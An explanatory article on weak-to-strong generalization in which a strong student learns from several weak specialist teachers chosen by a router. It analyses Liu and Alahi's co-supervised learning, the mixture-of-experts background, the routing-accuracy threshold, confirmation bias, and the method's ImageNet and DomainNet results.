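# Supervising a strong model with several specialist weak teachers and a learned router

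## What it means to divide supervision among weak specialists

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable pretrained model can become more accurate than the less capable model whose labels it learns from. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, study it as a stand-in for a problem they expect to face later, when people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The *weak teacher* is the less capable model or person that supplies the labels, and the *strong student* is the more capable pretrained model that learns from them.

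Most experiments use one weak teacher, but human expertise is divided among specialists. A radiologist and a tax lawyer each know a small area well, and nobody knows all the areas. That suggests replacing the single teacher with several weak specialists and deciding which to believe on each example. The benefit is less obvious than it sounds, because whatever chooses between the specialists doesn't know the right answers.

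### The setup with one teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI project, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual experimental setup for this subject. For their language tasks, they split each dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it further on a particular task) using the true labels of one half, then used it to label the other half. Then they fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels. That version's score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the larger model can do with correct supervision. The ceiling can be computed only because people can already check these tasks, which they could not do in the situation the experiment imitates.

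The students usually landed somewhere between teacher and ceiling, and Burns and colleagues measured where with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it has reached the ceiling. In one of their experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the student was a simple classifier on top of features from DINO, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. The teacher scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its PGR was 41.5%. With a smaller DINO model, the student scored 60.7% and the ceiling was 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. The smaller student had a higher PGR despite its lower accuracy because PGR measures the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers,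 and its gap was only 7.1 points.

A teacher's labels can be hard or soft. A *hard label* is a single answer, such as "fox". A *soft label* gives the teacher's probability for each possible answer, such as 0.55 for fox, 0.40 for dog, and the remaining 0.05 spread over the other answers. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label was the weak model's most likely move. Soft labels seem especially useful with several teachers because they carry some information about how uncertain each teacher is.

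### Several teachers, and three ways to combine them

A *generalist* teacher learns from the whole range of inputs or classes, while a *specialist* learns from part of it. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) proposed supervising a strong student with several specialists. They argued that human experts are hard to improve but already exist in many sub-domains, and that together they may know far more than any one expert.

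The simplest way to use several teachers is to average their soft labels or take a vote over their hard ones. This works when most teachers are right. Liu and Alahi point out that it fails when only one or a few of them know the answer, which is the situation that specialisation creates. Suppose eight teachers label a photograph of a bird, and the only one who knows birds gives the correct species a probability of 0.8. If the other seven each give the correct species zero and the same wrong species 0.3, the average is 0.1 for the correct species and about 0.26 for the wrong one.

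One can instead give each teacher a single trust weight for all inputs. These weights are easy to learn because there is only one per teacher. For squared error and a linear student, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that if one uses n true labels to choose the weights for m teachers, the expected extra error from choosing imperfectly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. But a fixed weight can't reflect that a specialist is better on some inputs than on others, so raising the bird expert's weight improves the labels on birds but worsens those on cars.

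The remaining option is *routing*, where a rule picks one teacher for each input. Sometimes the right teacher is known in advance. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) mixes four reasoning tasks in training and pairs every example with the specialist for its task, so it needs no learned router. The student beat the matching specialist on all four tasks, and its average of 58.77 was 14.12 points above the specialists' average. This result is encouraging for the use of specialists, but the student also received rewards from an automatic verifier that checks answers, and weak supervision normally lacks such a source of truth.

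When nobody knows which domain an input belongs to, trusting the most confident teacher can favour one that is confident on most inputs over one that knows the input well. *MOPD-Router* (2026) reports this problem in a student learning from three teachers, for mathematics, code and instruction-following. The mathematics teacher was more confident in general and ranked first at about 70% of token positions (a token is a word or piece of a word), against about 9% for the code teacher. Normalising each teacher's confidence removed the imbalance and left average weights of roughly a third each. These near-equal averages don't show that each token went to the right teacher, but they do show how much of the original preference came from one teacher's general confidence rather than its knowledge of the input.

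With only one teacher, the routing problem becomes whether to use its label at all. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes this approach and estimates, before training begins, which weak labels to trust.

### Mixtures of experts and the missing label

Learning to route is an old problem with a good solution when true labels are available. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) describes a system of several small networks, the *experts*, and a *gating network* that takes the input and assigns each expert a probability. Earlier versions compared the true output with a blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to cancel the error the others left, and many experts ended up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues changed the error function so that the gate picks a single expert, which must produce the whole answer. The experts then compete for cases,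 and an expert gains responsibility for cases where its error is below the weighted average and loses it where its error is above.

They tested this on recordings of four vowels that form two easily confused pairs. Each expert could draw only a straight line between classes. Some experts specialised in one pair and some in the other, and only two or three experts stayed active in each run. The mixtures needed about half as many training passes as ordinary networks of similar size. All of them reached 90% test accuracy, so on this small task dividing the labour made training faster but did not improve accuracy.

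*Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) arranges experts and gates in a tree and trains them by *expectation-maximization* (EM), which suits problems that would be easy if one missing piece of information were known. Here the missing piece is which expert is responsible for each example. If that were known, one could fit each expert to its own examples and train the gate as an ordinary classifier. Since it isn't, EM alternates between guessing which expert is responsible for each example and refitting the experts and gates to those guesses.

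In the guessing step, the algorithm starts from the gate's probability g_i for expert i, which depends on the input alone, and corrects it using P_i(y), the probability that expert i gave to the true output y:

h_i = g_i P_i(y) / Σ_j g_j P_j(y)

If the gate gives two experts equal probability, and the experts gave the true label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their responsibilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In the refitting step, each expert learns from the example in proportion to its responsibility, and the gate learns to predict those responsibilities from the input. The cycle then repeats. Each round raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged, so in practice the process settles at a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall. On a simulated robot arm, this method reached a relative error of 0.10 in 35 passes through the data. A standard network reached 0.09 in 5,500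 passes, excluding the five of its ten runs that failed.

Once trained, the gate needs only the input, but training it requires the true output y to determine which expert came closest. In weak supervision, y isn't available. The teachers' own labels can't replace it, since every teacher agrees perfectly with itself. Liu and Alahi rule out an ordinary learned gate for this reason and use the student's current prediction in place of y. The EM guarantee applies to a fixed set of observed outputs, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a substitute that changes as the student learns.

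Statisticians can judge annotators without true labels by measuring how often they agree. Li and Cai note that these methods assume conditional independence, meaning that, given the true answer, one teacher's mistakes don't help predict another's. This assumption is less likely to hold for specialists, because seven teachers who know nothing about birds may well make the same mistake about a bird.

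### How good a router has to be

So any router for weak teachers will make mistakes, and a generalist needs no router. A short calculation shows how many mistakes are affordable. Let s be the probability that a specialist is right inside its domain, o the probability that it is right outside, and g the probability that a generalist is right. If the router finds the matching specialist on a fraction r of inputs, the routed labels are right with probability rs + (1 − r)o. Given that s is larger than o, this exceeds g when

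r > (g − o) / (s − o)

If specialists are right on 80% of inputs in their own area (s = 0.8) and 30% outside it (o = 0.3), and a generalist is right on 60% (g = 0.6), the router has to be right more than 60% of the time to beat the generalist, since (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. If o = 0, as happens when specialists divide up the classes and can't name an answer outside their share, the threshold rises to 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. A router that is right on 70% of inputs would therefore beat the generalist in the first case, with 65% label accuracy, but not in the second, with 56%.

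If s is no higher than g, then even *oracle routing*, which uses the true label to choose the specialist, can't beat the generalist. Specialisation doesn't necessarily raise s. Jordan and Jacobs warned that dividing the data can reduce an estimator's bias but generally increases its variance, because each expert fits a simpler problem with fewer examples. Finer division also makes routing harder. Choosing at random between two specialists with equal-sized domains gives r = 0.5, while choosing among eight gives r = 0.125.

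The formula is exact if s means accuracy on the inputs that the router gets right and o means accuracy on those it gets wrong. But these numbers can differ from the specialists' ordinary test scores, because routers probably do better on easy inputs, where the specialists also do better.

A pool of generalists is harder to beat than one generalist. If three generalists are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 64.8% of the time. With s = 0.8 and o = 0.3, the router then needs to be right on about 70% of inputs. Real models' errors overlap, so the threshold would normally fall between 60% and 70%.

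### Better labels and better students

Even if a router clears the threshold, the student may not improve. Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak teacher and varied only where the errors fell. They flipped labels at random in one set, on the longest inputs in another, and on the inputs where the ceiling model was least confident in a third. The resulting students differed greatly. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so with enough data a student can learn the correct labels despite them. When the researchers built teachers whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on its teachers.

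In a small example from Li and Cai, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, made up of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. The student can represent only one of these directions, and would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. It filters out the teachers' error in the direction it can't represent, so it ends with an error of 2 + 1 = 3 if the large error lies there, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than its teachers, if the large error lies in the other direction. The proof covers squared error and linear learners, and the experiments are all synthetic, so the size of the effect in large language models is an open question. But the qualitative point fits what Burns and colleagues found with real models.

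This matters for routers because misrouting can have a pattern too. A router that errs at random scatters wrong labels around the dataset. A router that sends every wolf to the specialist in dog breeds produces a consistent rule, and strong students are good at learning rules. Two routers with the same r could therefore train very different students. (Nobody in these experiments tested this directly; it's an extrapolation from the work on single teachers.)

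More data won't necessarily fix the problem either. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data, a student naively trained to fit the weak labels should imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a related result in a theoretical framework where plain training on weak labels doesn't converge on the true function.

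### Three tests of success

A claim that specialists "worked" could mean that the student is more accurate than its teachers' labels, that the scheme beat simpler options such as the best single teacher or a plain average, or that the student reached the ceiling. Li and Cai separate versions of these claims for a linear student and prove that none implies another. Reaching the ceiling doesn't guarantee beating the teachers, because the teachers could be better than anything the student can represent, although calling them "weak" normally excludes that case.

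Whether to divide supervision among specialists depends on how the resulting student compares with students trained by simpler methods. Beating the best single teacher's own score is too low a bar, because a student trained on that teacher's labels would probably beat it too. Suppose routed specialists produce labels with 50% accuracy and the student trained on them reaches 62%. The same student trained on one generalist's labels reaches 66%, and the ceiling is 75%. The specialists' student beats its own labels by 12 points, but the generalist is still the better choice. PGR alone can hide this, because its value depends on which teacher's score goes into the formula.

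## How co-supervised learning assigns teachers and filters labels

Co-supervised learning, which Liu and Alahi proposed in 2024, chooses among weak specialists without true labels. It uses the student's current prediction in place of the true label and trains the student on the label from the specialist closest to that prediction. This is only partly circular, because the chosen specialist can still disagree with the student.

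### Teachers in levels

Liu and Alahi arrange their fixed teachers in levels. Level 0 has a single generalist, and each later level divides the whole domain among more specialists than the level before. Their main experiment uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and has four levels with one, two, four and eight teachers. Each of the eight teachers at the last level covers 125 classes.

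In theory, the teachers' collective label is a sum over the domains an input might belong to. With two levels of specialists, it is

p(y | x) = Σ_z1 p(z1 | x) Σ_z2 p(z2 | x, z1) p(y | x, z2)

where x is the input, y is a possible label, z1 is a broad domain and z2 is a narrower one. If a photo shows an animal with probability 0.9, and an animal in that photo would be wild with probability 0.8, the wildlife specialist's probabilities count with a weight of 0.72. In practice the method doesn't compute this sum. It works down the levels and picks one specialist per input at each. This is possible because every level has a complete set of teachers, whereas in the tree of Jordan and Jacobs only the experts at the ends of the branches produce outputs.

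The specialists' advantage comes from concentrated training. In *Co-Supervised Learning in Visual Recognition*, the code that Liu and Alahi released, every teacher trains one layer on top of AlexNet's frozen features and draws the same number of training images. A specialist draws all of its images from its own classes, so each of the eight sees its classes about eight times as often as the generalist does. This avoids the shortage of examples per expert that dividing the data usually causes, but the eight specialists together use eight times as much training as the one generalist.

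### The algorithm

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the student on the generalist's labels, as in ordinary weak-to-strong training.
2. Move to the next level and collect a label for every input from every specialist there.
3. Use the student's current predictions to choose one specialist for each input.
4. Discard the labels that look unreliable.
5. Fine-tune the student on the remaining labels, then return to step 2 until no levels are left.

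The student trains once at each level, so it trains four times when the levels have one, two, four and eight teachers. The released code starts the student's trainable layer from scratch each time. Only the previous student's predictions carry over to the next level, where the method uses them to choose which teacher labels each image and which labels to keep.

### Routing by agreement

In step 3, the method takes the student's prediction ŷ and estimates how likely each specialist z is to be the right one:

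p(z | x, ŷ) ∝ p(z | x) × p(ŷ | x, z)

The term p(z | x) is a domain prior, which can come from a separate domain classifier or be equal for all specialists. The term p(ŷ | x, z) is the probability that the specialist gives to the student's prediction. If the specialists' domains don't overlap, the method picks the specialist with the highest product of these two terms.

Suppose the student classifies a photo as an otter. A wildlife teacher gives "otter" a probability of 0.40, a pets teacher gives it 0.10, and a household-objects teacher gives it 0.02. With equal priors, the wildlife teacher's posterior probability is 0.40 / 0.52, or 0.77, so the method assigns the photo to that teacher. But the wildlife teacher's most likely label is "beaver", at 0.55, so with hard labels the student trains on that label.

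So the student's prediction selected the teacher, which then supplied the label. If the animal is a beaver, the routing has corrected the student's mistake. The student recognised roughly what kind of animal it was, which was enough to find the right specialist, and the specialist could tell the two species apart. Liu and Alahi have this case in mind when they argue that the assigned label need not match the student's guess. If the animal is an otter, though, the routing has replaced a correct prediction with a wrong label. Routing improves the labels only when the specialist is more accurate than the student within the specialist's domain.

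The prior can change which teacher is chosen. If a domain classifier gave the pets teacher a prior of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the products would be 0.04 for the wildlife teacher, 0.08 for the pets teacher and 0.002 for the household-objects teacher, so the photo would go to the pets teacher.

With equal priors, if any teacher gives the student's prediction a probability above one half, the chosen teacher does too, and its label repeats the prediction. Corrections are therefore possible only on inputs where no teacher goes above one half. There may be many such inputs with a thousand classes, but there are few with two, because a teacher that gives one answer less than half must prefer the other. With two classes, the routed label can differ from the student's prediction only if every teacher disagrees with the student. Liu and Alahi tested only image classification, and they say it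 is unclear how the findings translate to language understanding or to reward modelling (training a model to score outputs by how much people would prefer them). Two-way choices are common in both, which is a reason to doubt that the findings carry over.

When the specialists divide up the classes, only one covers the class that the student predicts, so the released code sends the image to that specialist and ignores the teachers' probabilities. This lookup also avoids a problem with hard labels. If the student predicts "otter" and every teacher outputs only some other class, such as "beaver", they all give "otter" a probability of zero and can't be ranked by their agreement with the student.

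The lookup makes it easy to see how good the router will be. It succeeds whenever the student is right, and also when the student is wrong but its prediction falls in the correct specialist's share of the classes. If a is the student's accuracy and c is the fraction of its errors that stay within the correct share, the router is right on a fraction

r = a + (1 − a)c

If a student is 65% accurate and its errors land on the other classes at random, then with two specialists about half of those errors still fall within the right specialist's classes (c ≈ 0.5), and the student picks the right specialist about 83% of the time (r ≈ 83%). With eight specialists, c drops to about 0.12 and r to about 69%. Specialists that divide up the classes need r to be above the 75% threshold worked out earlier to beat the generalist, so two would beat it but eight would not.

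Models mostly confuse similar classes, and ImageNet's class order tends to put similar classes together, so a student that misclassifies an image will often still send it to the right specialist. But some similar classes are split between specialists. Counting from zero, the Alaskan malamute is class 249 and the Siberian husky is class 250, and Liu and Alahi's four-way and eight-way divisions both separate the two. A student that mistakes a malamute for a Siberian husky will send the image to a specialist that has never trained on malamutes.

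### The two consistency filters

Some inputs will be too hard for all the specialists, and Liu and Alahi would rather drop a misleading label than let the student learn from it. Shi, Cheng and colleagues offer some support for this in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, where they report that strong models overfit significantly to weak supervision because they are powerful enough to fit the wrong labels too.

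A standard remedy is the *small-loss trick*, which ranks labels by how far they are from the student's prediction and discards the furthest. This requires a rough estimate of the share of labels that are wrong. People often get this estimate from a few examples that experts have relabelled, but weak supervision assumes that no such experts exist. Other methods estimate the share without experts, but they assume that models or examples are independent, and Liu and Alahi found the resulting estimates far from what they observed.

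They use agreement thresholds instead. Each specialist first teaches a *local student*, a version of the strong model that learns only from that specialist's labels. The *global student* is the one that the procedure ultimately produces. Two tests then apply:

- *Teacher-student consistency* requires the specialist's label to agree with its local student's prediction. The local student learns the general pattern in the specialist's labels, so this can expose labels that don't fit the pattern.
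- *Local-global consistency* requires the local student's prediction to agree with the global student's. This can expose a specialist whose whole pattern is odd.

The experiments use top-3 agreement as the threshold, so a label counts as consistent if it is among the student's three most likely classes. The filtering happens before the new global student exists, so the second test presumably uses the global student from the previous level.

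In the otter example, suppose the wildlife teacher's local student ranks beaver first, otter second and mink third, while the global student ranks otter first, beaver second and mink third. The teacher's label, "beaver", is in the local student's top three, so it passes the first check. The local student's top prediction, also "beaver", is in the global student's top three, so the global student trains on the label. If the global student's top three had been otter, mink and seal, the label would have failed the second check.

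The choice of three matters a lot because a top-1 threshold would keep "beaver" only if the global student already predicted it. Every surviving label would then repeat the student's own prediction, so the training data would contain no corrections. A looser threshold keeps corrections that rank high among the student's predictions, but it also keeps more of the teachers' mistakes. In a task with only two classes, the filter must either reject every correction (top-1) or accept every label (top-2).

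The released code, which its documentation describes as minimalistic, has no local students and filters differently. It measures what share of the routed labels are in the previous student's top three. If 70% are, it keeps 70% of the labels, starting with those to which the student gives the highest probability. It can therefore keep a label outside the top three over one inside it, such as a fourth-place label with a probability of 0.15 over a second-place label with 0.05. When filtering leaves a smaller dataset, the code makes more passes through it to keep the total amount of training about the same.

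### How much of expectation-maximization is left

Liu and Alahi compare their method to expectation-maximization, with teacher assignment as the guessing step and student training as the refitting step.

Dempster, Laird and Rubin proved in 1977 that EM updates never lower the likelihood of the observed outputs. Jordan and Xu (1993), in *Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures*, showed that, with enough data from a mixture of experts, every update points at least partly in the direction in which the log likelihood rises fastest.

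One difference is that the teachers in co-supervised learning never change, but that alone doesn't rule out expectation-maximization. In *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*, Xu, Jordan and Hinton applied it to classifiers that were already complete and learned only the gate. Combining two classifiers with test accuracies of 89.2% and 92.7% this way raised accuracy to 99.0%, although the gate learned from true labels.

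The main obstacle is that the labels are missing, and the guarantee doesn't cover a stand-in that keeps changing. The mixture also has nothing left to improve, because the teachers are frozen, and so is the prior if it is equal for all of them. Only the student learns, and it isn't part of the mixture. There is also no obvious quantity that both steps improve. In the otter example, routing favoured the wildlife teacher for the probability it gave to "otter", but training then pushed the student towards "beaver".

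Whenever the student's prediction is correct, the routing calculation is the same as the classical one for the same teachers and prior. The method doesn't have to converge, because it makes one pass per level and stops. Even a proof that agreement between the student and its chosen teachers always rises would be a weak guarantee, since they can agree more and more while both are wrong.

### The circularity objection

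The student picks the teacher, learns from that teacher's label, and helps decide which labels to keep. When the student is wrong, each of these steps can keep the mistake from being corrected.

Suppose the generalist usually labels photos of wolves as huskies, and the student has learned to do the same. Given a photo of a wolf, the pets teacher, which has never trained on wolves, gives "husky" a probability of 0.60. The wildlife teacher gives "wolf" 0.85 and "husky" only 0.05, and the household-objects teacher gives "husky" 0.01. With equal priors, the pets teacher wins with a posterior of 0.60 / 0.66, or 0.91. The wildlife teacher loses because it correctly gives "husky" a low probability. The student then trains on "husky" again. The filters keep this label because the pets teacher, its local student and the global student would all predict it. The student becomes more confident in its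 error and carries it into the next level.

Choosing the most confident teacher would have worked here. A softer version of agreement, which weights each teacher's probabilities by the student's, might have worked too, because it counts the student's close second choice, "wolf", as well as its top prediction. If the student gives "husky" 0.55 and "wolf" 0.40, the pets teacher scores 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, assuming it gives "wolf" zero probability. The wildlife teacher scores 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.37 and gets the photo.

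The same problem arises when a model trains on its own predictions, or *pseudo-labels*. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) showed that naive pseudo-labelling overfits to incorrect labels, an effect known as *confirmation bias*. Co-supervised learning has the advantage that its labels come from other models, which can contradict the student. But Arazo and colleagues reduced the bias partly by putting a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every training batch, and a student with only weak teachers has no such examples.

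In the released code, the student routes the same images it has just trained on, which adds to the risk. If the student has partly memorised the generalist's label for a particular wolf image, its prediction for that image provides little independent check on the label. Training on half of the images and routing the other half would reduce this problem.

Liu and Alahi's answer lies in how they designed the method: it starts from the generalist, specialises gradually and discards doubtful labels.

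Starting from the generalist gives the student a rough idea of the whole domain before it has to route anything. Work on pseudo-labels suggests that a good start helps. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the accuracy of early pseudo-labels affects the extent of confirmation bias, and that better early labels improved the final model. But the quality of the start depends on the generalist. When Liu and Alahi varied how long their generalist trained, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered less of the performance gap with weaker generalists. The first router is therefore likely to be worst when the teachers are furthest behind the student, which is the situation the method is meant for.

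Gradual specialisation works better, at least for some errors. With two specialists, the malamute and the Siberian husky fall in the same half of the classes, so a student that confuses them still finds the right teacher. That teacher may correct the student before the four-way division separates the two breeds. But if pets and wildlife are separate from the start, every later division keeps them apart, and a photo of a wolf that the student mistakes for a pet goes to the wrong side at every level unless the student learns better from other wolves. On ImageNet, the student's routing captured about two-thirds of the accuracy gain available from oracle routing, so errors of this kind didn't cancel most of the gain there.

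Discarding labels helps least with the circularity problem, because the filters detect disagreement, and there is none when the student shares a teacher's mistake. Suppose that out of 100 routed labels, 70 are right, 20 are stray mistakes by the teachers, and 10 are mistakes that the student shares. If the filters remove 15 of the stray mistakes and 5 of the right labels, 80 labels remain and their accuracy rises from 70% to 81%. All 10 shared mistakes remain, and they now make up 12.5% of the labels instead of 10%.

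*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* provides a theoretical analysis of label refinement, in which the strong model improves the weak labels before training on them, and finds that an irreducible error remains. The analysis doesn't cover routing between specialists, but a wolf that the generalist, the student and the pets teacher all label as a husky would also be hard for refinement to correct, because the student's own prediction would match the wrong label.

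## What co-supervised learning achieved on ImageNet and DomainNet

Letting a fallible student choose its own teachers helped in Liu and Alahi's 2024 experiments. On ImageNet and DomainNet, their method recovered roughly 15 percentage points more of the gap between the generalist and the ceiling than ordinary training on one generalist's labels did. It's unclear how much of this gain came from specialisation, because the specialists probably had more training per class than the generalist, and on ImageNet the choice of specialist already contains part of the answer.

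### The two experiments

The teachers use frozen features from AlexNet, and the student uses frozen features from DINOv2 ViT-B/14, a much newer vision model that learned from unlabelled images. Liu and Alahi trained only a linear classifier on top of these features for each teacher and for the student. They trained the teachers' classifiers for one epoch (one pass through the training data) to test the method with teachers much weaker than the student. They then trained the student on the teachers' labels for a separate set of images.

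On ImageNet, each specialist covers some of the classes. On DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object in six visual styles, each specialist covers some of the styles. At the first level, one specialist covers clip art, quick drawings and sketches, and the other covers infographics, paintings and photographs. At the second level, every style has its own specialist.

| | ImageNet | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
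| Specialists differ in | object classes | visual style |
| Specialists at each level | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 6 |
| Share of each specialist | 500, 250 or 125 classes | three styles or one |
| Student's training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Gain in PGR, hard labels | over 15 points | 17 points |
| Gain in PGR, soft labels | over 15 points | 14 points |

The gains are averages over three random seeds. In the released code, changing the seed changes which images the student trains on, but the teachers stay the same. The three runs therefore don't measure how much the results would vary with a different set of teachers.

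### Weaker teachers and lower recovery

Liu and Alahi began their case for specialists with an experiment on a single teacher. They trained AlexNet's classifier for different lengths of time and used each version to teach the same kind of student, which had a ceiling of 74%. The student recovered much of the remaining gap when the teacher was close to that ceiling, but PGR fell steadily as the teacher got weaker.

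A weaker teacher therefore hurts the student in two ways, through its own lower accuracy and through a lower PGR. Suppose a teacher with 60% accuracy produces a student with 67%, which is a PGR of 50%. If the teacher's accuracy fell to 40% and PGR stayed at 50%, the student would reach 57%. If PGR also fell to 30%, the student would reach only about 50%.

PGR is unreliable when the teacher is close to the ceiling. With a gap of 4 points, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 25 points. But a steady fall across a wide range of teachers is unlikely to be noise. A more serious limitation is that all these teachers were weak because they had too little training, and people may be weak supervisors for other reasons. Liu and Alahi present the result as a rough guide to what might happen with models more capable than people. If it holds there, better supervision becomes more valuable as the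 gap between models and people grows.

### Oracle and learned routing on ImageNet

To measure how accurate the specialists' combined labels could be, Liu and Alahi first used oracle routing. Label accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points with each doubling of the number of specialists, for a total of more than 15 points from one teacher to eight. Routing by the student's predictions gave about two-thirds of this rise, or roughly 10 points.

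With eight specialists, the remaining 5-point gap between oracle and learned routing means that about 5% of all images went to the wrong specialist when the right one would have labelled them correctly. The gap measures this share because a misrouted image almost always gets a wrong label. In the released code, each specialist has an output for all 1,000 classes but trains only on images from its own share. This pushes down its outputs for all other classes, so it almost never predicts one of them.

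The router's total error rate is higher, because some misrouted images would have received a wrong label anyway. If the right specialist would have labeled half of the misrouted images correctly, the student misrouted about 10% of all images. If it would have labeled only a quarter correctly, the student misrouted about 20%. Either way, the student routed images correctly much more often than the 69% calculated earlier for a 65% accurate student whose mistakes land on random classes.

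The rise in oracle accuracy is weaker evidence for specialisation than it looks. Knowing which of eight specialists covers the true class rules out 875 of the 1,000 possible answers, and this would help any teacher. Suppose a generalist gives a photo of a beaver a probability of 0.30 for "teddy bear" and 0.25 for "beaver". Restricting it to 125 classes that include beavers but not teddy bears might correct its answer without making it any better at recognising beavers.

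Liu and Alahi note that the improvement hadn't levelled off at eight specialists and suggest that more might help. But with 1,000 specialists, each covering one class, oracle routing would be 100% accurate even if the specialists had learned nothing, because choosing the specialist would be the same as choosing the label. Learned routing would return the student's own prediction as its label. So dividing the classes more finely eventually turns the method into self-training, and oracle accuracy can't show when that starts.

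A simple control would separate the two effects by keeping the generalist, using the student's prediction to choose a group of 125 classes, and letting the generalist pick its most likely answer within that group. If this captured most of the 10-point gain, the specialists' extra knowledge would matter little. Liu and Alahi don't report such a test.

### How much the student improved

The reported gains of 15%, 17% and 14% are more likely percentage points than relative increases, because Liu and Alahi describe them as differences "in performance gap recovery" and the released plotting code expresses PGR as a percentage. If the baseline PGR were 40%, a gain of 15 points would raise it to 55%, while a relative increase of 15% would raise it to only 46%.

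That code also measures PGR against the generalist's accuracy at every level, so the baseline doesn't change with the teachers and a higher PGR always means a more accurate student. PGR gains can therefore be converted to approximate gains in ordinary accuracy. If the generalist is 40% accurate and the ceiling is 74%, 15 points of PGR correspond to 0.15 × 34, or about 5 points of accuracy. If the generalist's accuracy is between 30% and 50%, the gain is about 4 to 7 points.

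The student seems to gain less than the labels do, since routing alone made the labels about 10 points more accurate. This makes sense if the student would have overcome some of the mistakes that the specialists corrected anyway. Still, a gain of 4 to 7 points is far too large to be due to the choice of test images, because the standard error of an accuracy score on 10,000 images is only about half a point.

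The ceiling is more doubtful. The 74% comes from the single-teacher experiment, for which Liu and Alahi cite the original DINO model. The released code uses the same number with a smaller DINOv2 than the one they describe in their main experiments. If the actual ceiling were 80% and the generalist's accuracy 40%, a 5-point gain in accuracy would raise PGR by about 13 points instead of 15. The improvement would remain, but its size in PGR is less certain than reported.

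The code also records the student's highest test accuracy across all epochs. A supervisor without true labels couldn't choose the best epoch this way. The single-teacher baseline gets the same advantage, so the comparison is mostly fair. But filtered datasets get more epochs, which makes the best one look slightly better by chance. This probably explains very little of a gain this large.

Liu and Alahi report that adding specialists improved PGR and that filtering helped further in every setting, with hard or soft labels. The numbers in their text are for specialists and filtering combined, so the 15 points shouldn't count as the effect of specialists alone. To isolate the effect of filtering, one would also want to filter the generalist's labels and train the student a second time, but the released code never filters at the generalist level.

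### Specialists that share the same classes

DomainNet avoids the main problem with the ImageNet result because choosing the right specialist reveals much less about the label. Knowing that an image is a sketch doesn't rule out any of the 345 objects. The gains of 17 and 14 points on DomainNet are therefore better evidence that the specialists' knowledge helped.

The router's task also differs between the two datasets. On ImageNet, the student's predicted class identifies exactly one specialist, but on DomainNet every specialist can predict every class (assuming that each style includes all of them), so the predicted class doesn't identify the style. If the router uses agreement alone, it selects the teacher that gives the student's prediction the highest probability, regardless of which style that teacher specializes in.

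Suppose the student correctly labels a violin in a painting. The painting specialist gives "violin" a probability of 0.5, and the photograph specialist gives it 0.7. The router selects the photograph specialist because it agrees more with the student. That specialist doesn't match the image's style, but its label is still right. The share of images sent to the matching specialist is therefore a poor measure of this router. The router could produce better labels than an oracle that always chose by style, because a specialist in another style sometimes labels an image correctly when the matching specialist doesn't.

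The student's mistakes are a bigger problem, as with the wolf it classified as a husky. If the student classifies the violin as a guitar, the sketch specialist, which has never trained on paintings, may match that prediction most closely and be chosen to label the image.

Adding specialists makes this more likely, because any one of them can confirm the mistake. If each specialist has an independent 10% chance of giving the student's wrong answer a probability above one half, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two specialists and 47% with six. All the teachers use the same AlexNet features, so their mistakes probably overlap and the real increase would be smaller. The risk would still rise with more teachers, which is a concern for any scheme that searches a large pool of them for one that agrees with the student.

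A domain classifier could avoid this. One can often tell a painting from a sketch without knowing what either shows, so the router could choose by style and ignore the student's guess about the object. People can often choose a human expert the same way, as when a receptionist sends a tax question to a tax lawyer without knowing the answer. The method allows for a domain classifier, but Liu and Alahi don't specify whether they used one on DomainNet, and the released implementation covers only ImageNet. They also give no oracle result for DomainNet, so it's unclear how close the router came to the best possible choice of teachers.

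They report that going from two to six specialists helped particularly when they also filtered the labels. Their explanation is that more teachers provide more information for detecting bad labels. The result also fits another explanation, that specialists in one style make stranger mistakes on other styles than specialists in three styles do, which gives the filters more to remove.

### Comparisons the experiments leave out

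The only baseline is a single generalist, which may have been easy to beat. The single-teacher experiment had already shown that training a generalist for longer makes it a better teacher. An obvious comparison would be a generalist with eight times the training, to match the total for the eight ImageNet specialists. If it taught the student as well as the specialists did, the router would be unnecessary.

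Liu and Alahi also don't compare eight specialists with eight generalists. In this setup, a vote among eight generalists might not be much better than one generalist alone, because a linear classifier on fixed features has essentially one best solution, and with enough training all eight would make nearly the same predictions. A fair test would need generalists that differ in more than their random starting points, perhaps by using different pretrained features. Liu and Alahi also report no results for averaging the specialists' labels, which they argue against, or for trusting the most confident specialist.

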